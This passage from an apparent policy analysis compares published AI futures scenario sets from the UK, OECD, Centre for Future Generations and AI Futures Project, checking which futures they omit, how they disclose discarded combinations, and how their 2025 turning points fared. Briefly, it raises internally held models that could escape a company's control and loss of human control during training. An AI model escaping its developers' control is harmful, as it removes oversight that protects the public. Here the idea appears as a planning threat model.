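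The combination of slow capability growth and high adoption is missing under the original rule, but it appears if scores of 3 can count as either high or low. The UK annex suggests that this combination is likely, since use would probably be "relatively high even if models are relatively lower capability". It matters for gradual disempowerment because institutions can come to depend on AI that has stopped improving quickly. In the earlier example, the benefits agency lost its skilled staff even without yearly improvements in AI. A decade of slow progress could even make such changes easier by giving institutions time to reorganise around the tools they have.

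The team could include this pair without writing another scenario. Raising Open Frontier's scores for adoption and displacement from 3 to 4 would add four pairs and bring the total to 38. The story would need few changes, since its firms already give AI considerable autonomy and the most exposed sectors already lay off many workers.

The 2023 set covers 24 of the 40 pairs from its five factors. The 2026 set covers 23 on roughly the same five factors, so the update lost about as many pairs as it gained. Neither set has a factor for people's leverage or for rivals' power to block one another, so even covering every pair would not guarantee that either test future appeared.

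### What the teams disclose about discarded futures

The third test finds large differences between the teams.

| Set | Discarded combinations | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2023 | Numbers only: 19 failed the check, and 8 more were not developed | General criteria, with notes on which outcomes fit together |
| UK, 2026 | No new count | Explanations of changes to the earlier scenarios |
| OECD | None, because the scenarios form a ladder | The purpose of the ladder |
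| Centre for Future Generations | Four rules that remove 302 of 512 | A reason for each rule |
| AI Futures Project | None, because the team writes one path at a time | Comparison of Plan A with four alternatives |

The notes in the 2023 UK report describe only tendencies, so a reader can't use them to reconstruct the missing list of 19 combinations the team rejected. Experts thought, for instance, that low use of AI fitted best with open access and unsafe systems, but AI Disappoints, which made the final five, combines low use with controlled access and fairly safe systems.

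The 2026 annex comparing the two UK sets is more helpful. It explains, for example, that the team raised adoption in the scenario about lost jobs from 3 to 5 because mass displacement would require many firms to use AI. A reader who disagrees with that reasoning can restore the earlier version. The annex doesn't explain why the team left out any new combination.

The Centre discloses the most, but some readers will miss it because Özcan and colleagues published the stories separately and refer to the full study online for the method. The separate document places the five storylines on a chart with two axes, the speed of AI progress and how concentrated its development is. Someone who had only this document might mistake the set for a two-axis matrix and would not know that any rules had removed combinations. A half-page list of exclusions at the front would prevent this.

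### Looking back from December 2026

The fourth test checks whether a set left important developments out of all its scenarios. A scenario that didn't come true is not an error in itself, because scenarios are not forecasts. The 2023 UK set suits this test because each scenario gives several turning points for 2025, and the 2026 edition contains evidence about what happened.

| Turning point imagined for 2025 | Scenario | What happened |
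|---|---|---|
| An "AI bust" causes a brief financial crisis | AI Disappoints | External funding for AI companies grew by more than 200% in 2025 |
| Conflict disrupts the supply of advanced chips | Unpredictable Advanced AI | Developers went on building much more powerful computing clusters |
| A shortage of data centres pushes companies towards narrow AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | The leading companies built more capable general-purpose agents |
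| Low-priced AI from authoritarian states goes on sale worldwide | AI "Wild West" | DeepSeek released a cheap, powerful model in January 2025 |
| A breakthrough eases fears that progress is running out | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Reasoning models brought large gains, mainly through new training methods |

Two of the five turning points happened, at least roughly. That is a respectable result, because they belong to different futures and could not all have happened.

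The slowest scenario, AI Disappoints, became the most outdated. In it, AI systems in 2030 still struggle with tasks that take several steps and usually need close supervision. The Government Office for Science cites figures from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on the length of software task that leading models can complete about half the time. Measured by how long the tasks take people, that length grew from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. AI had therefore passed the set's slowest scenario about four years early, as it also passed the OECD's. A department that used AI Disappoints to prepare for slow progress was preparing for AI less capable than what already existed. In the replacement scenario, Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code by 2030, and the market crash moves from 2025 to 2028.

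A more serious omission from the 2023 set is a scenario in which a leading company keeps its best system to itself because the system is too powerful or dangerous. In Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, even the company that claims to have built AGI sells access at a price most people can afford.

The omission matters to a government planning to test AI models before release. All five scenarios suggest that dangerous systems are released to the public, where a rule about releases could cover them. Such a rule would not apply to a model that a company uses only internally, though that model could still escape the company's control.

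The Centre's set, published in July 2025, includes this possibility. In Diplomacy, companies use unrestricted models for their own research from late 2025 and sell the public much weaker ones. A safety-minded company later announces that it can't release its newest model safely and proposes a pause that would also cover internal models, because people could lose control during training. In Take-off, a company releases a model it calls AGI without telling the public that the model is already five months out of date. Anyone who tested a release rule against these stories would have found the problem. The set also includes Plateau, in which progress has stalled by late 2026. Plateau proved wrong, but the set was still useful because AI kept improving in other stories.

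The 2026 UK edition partly closes the gap. In Take-Off, the US government gets the best systems first and the public gets versions about six months behind, but this delay comes from state control rather than a company's doubts about its own model.

Hindsight can't yet settle whether the sets were wrong to leave out the two test futures, because both would take years to become recognisable.

### Are these gaps a fault?

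A defender of the published sets could object that the first test checked for two futures that critics already suspected were missing, so their absence doesn't show that the sets omit more than they should. The checklists are also strict, requiring a story a few pages long to meet five conditions. Partial coverage may be enough for some policies. Multipolar World would test a trade policy against most of what makes a stalemate difficult, including export limits, recurring crises and three rival blocs. The omission from the UK set matters more, because UK departments use that set as their common baseline.

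The 2030 horizon explains some of the results, because gradual disempowerment would have had only a few years to develop by then. The UK set treats it most directly in an outlook to 2040. But a longer timeline doesn't guarantee better coverage. *AI 2040* runs for more than a decade and Licensed Utopia ends in 2032, yet neither follows people losing influence step by step. The OECD has a better defence for gaps in its coverage than the UK team does, because it meant its scenarios only as a baseline, while the UK team designed its scenarios for every policy area.

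Wack worried about readers' limited attention, which is the strongest reason not to add more scenarios. The Centre shows that a team can sometimes include another future without adding a scenario, by giving an existing story a second ending.

The UK guidance offers another way to consider missing futures, which is to test a policy against shocks. Officials ask what would happen if a policy failed, a trend stopped or something unexpected occurred. They might think of a stalemate by asking what would happen if the race between the great powers stopped producing a leader. They would be less likely to think of gradual disempowerment, because it can result from policies that work and trends that continue. It would fit better in the outlook to 2040 that each UK scenario already has. The team could add about 100 words to each outlook on which uses of AI people could still reverse by then, and a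 minister could read all five additions in a few minutes.
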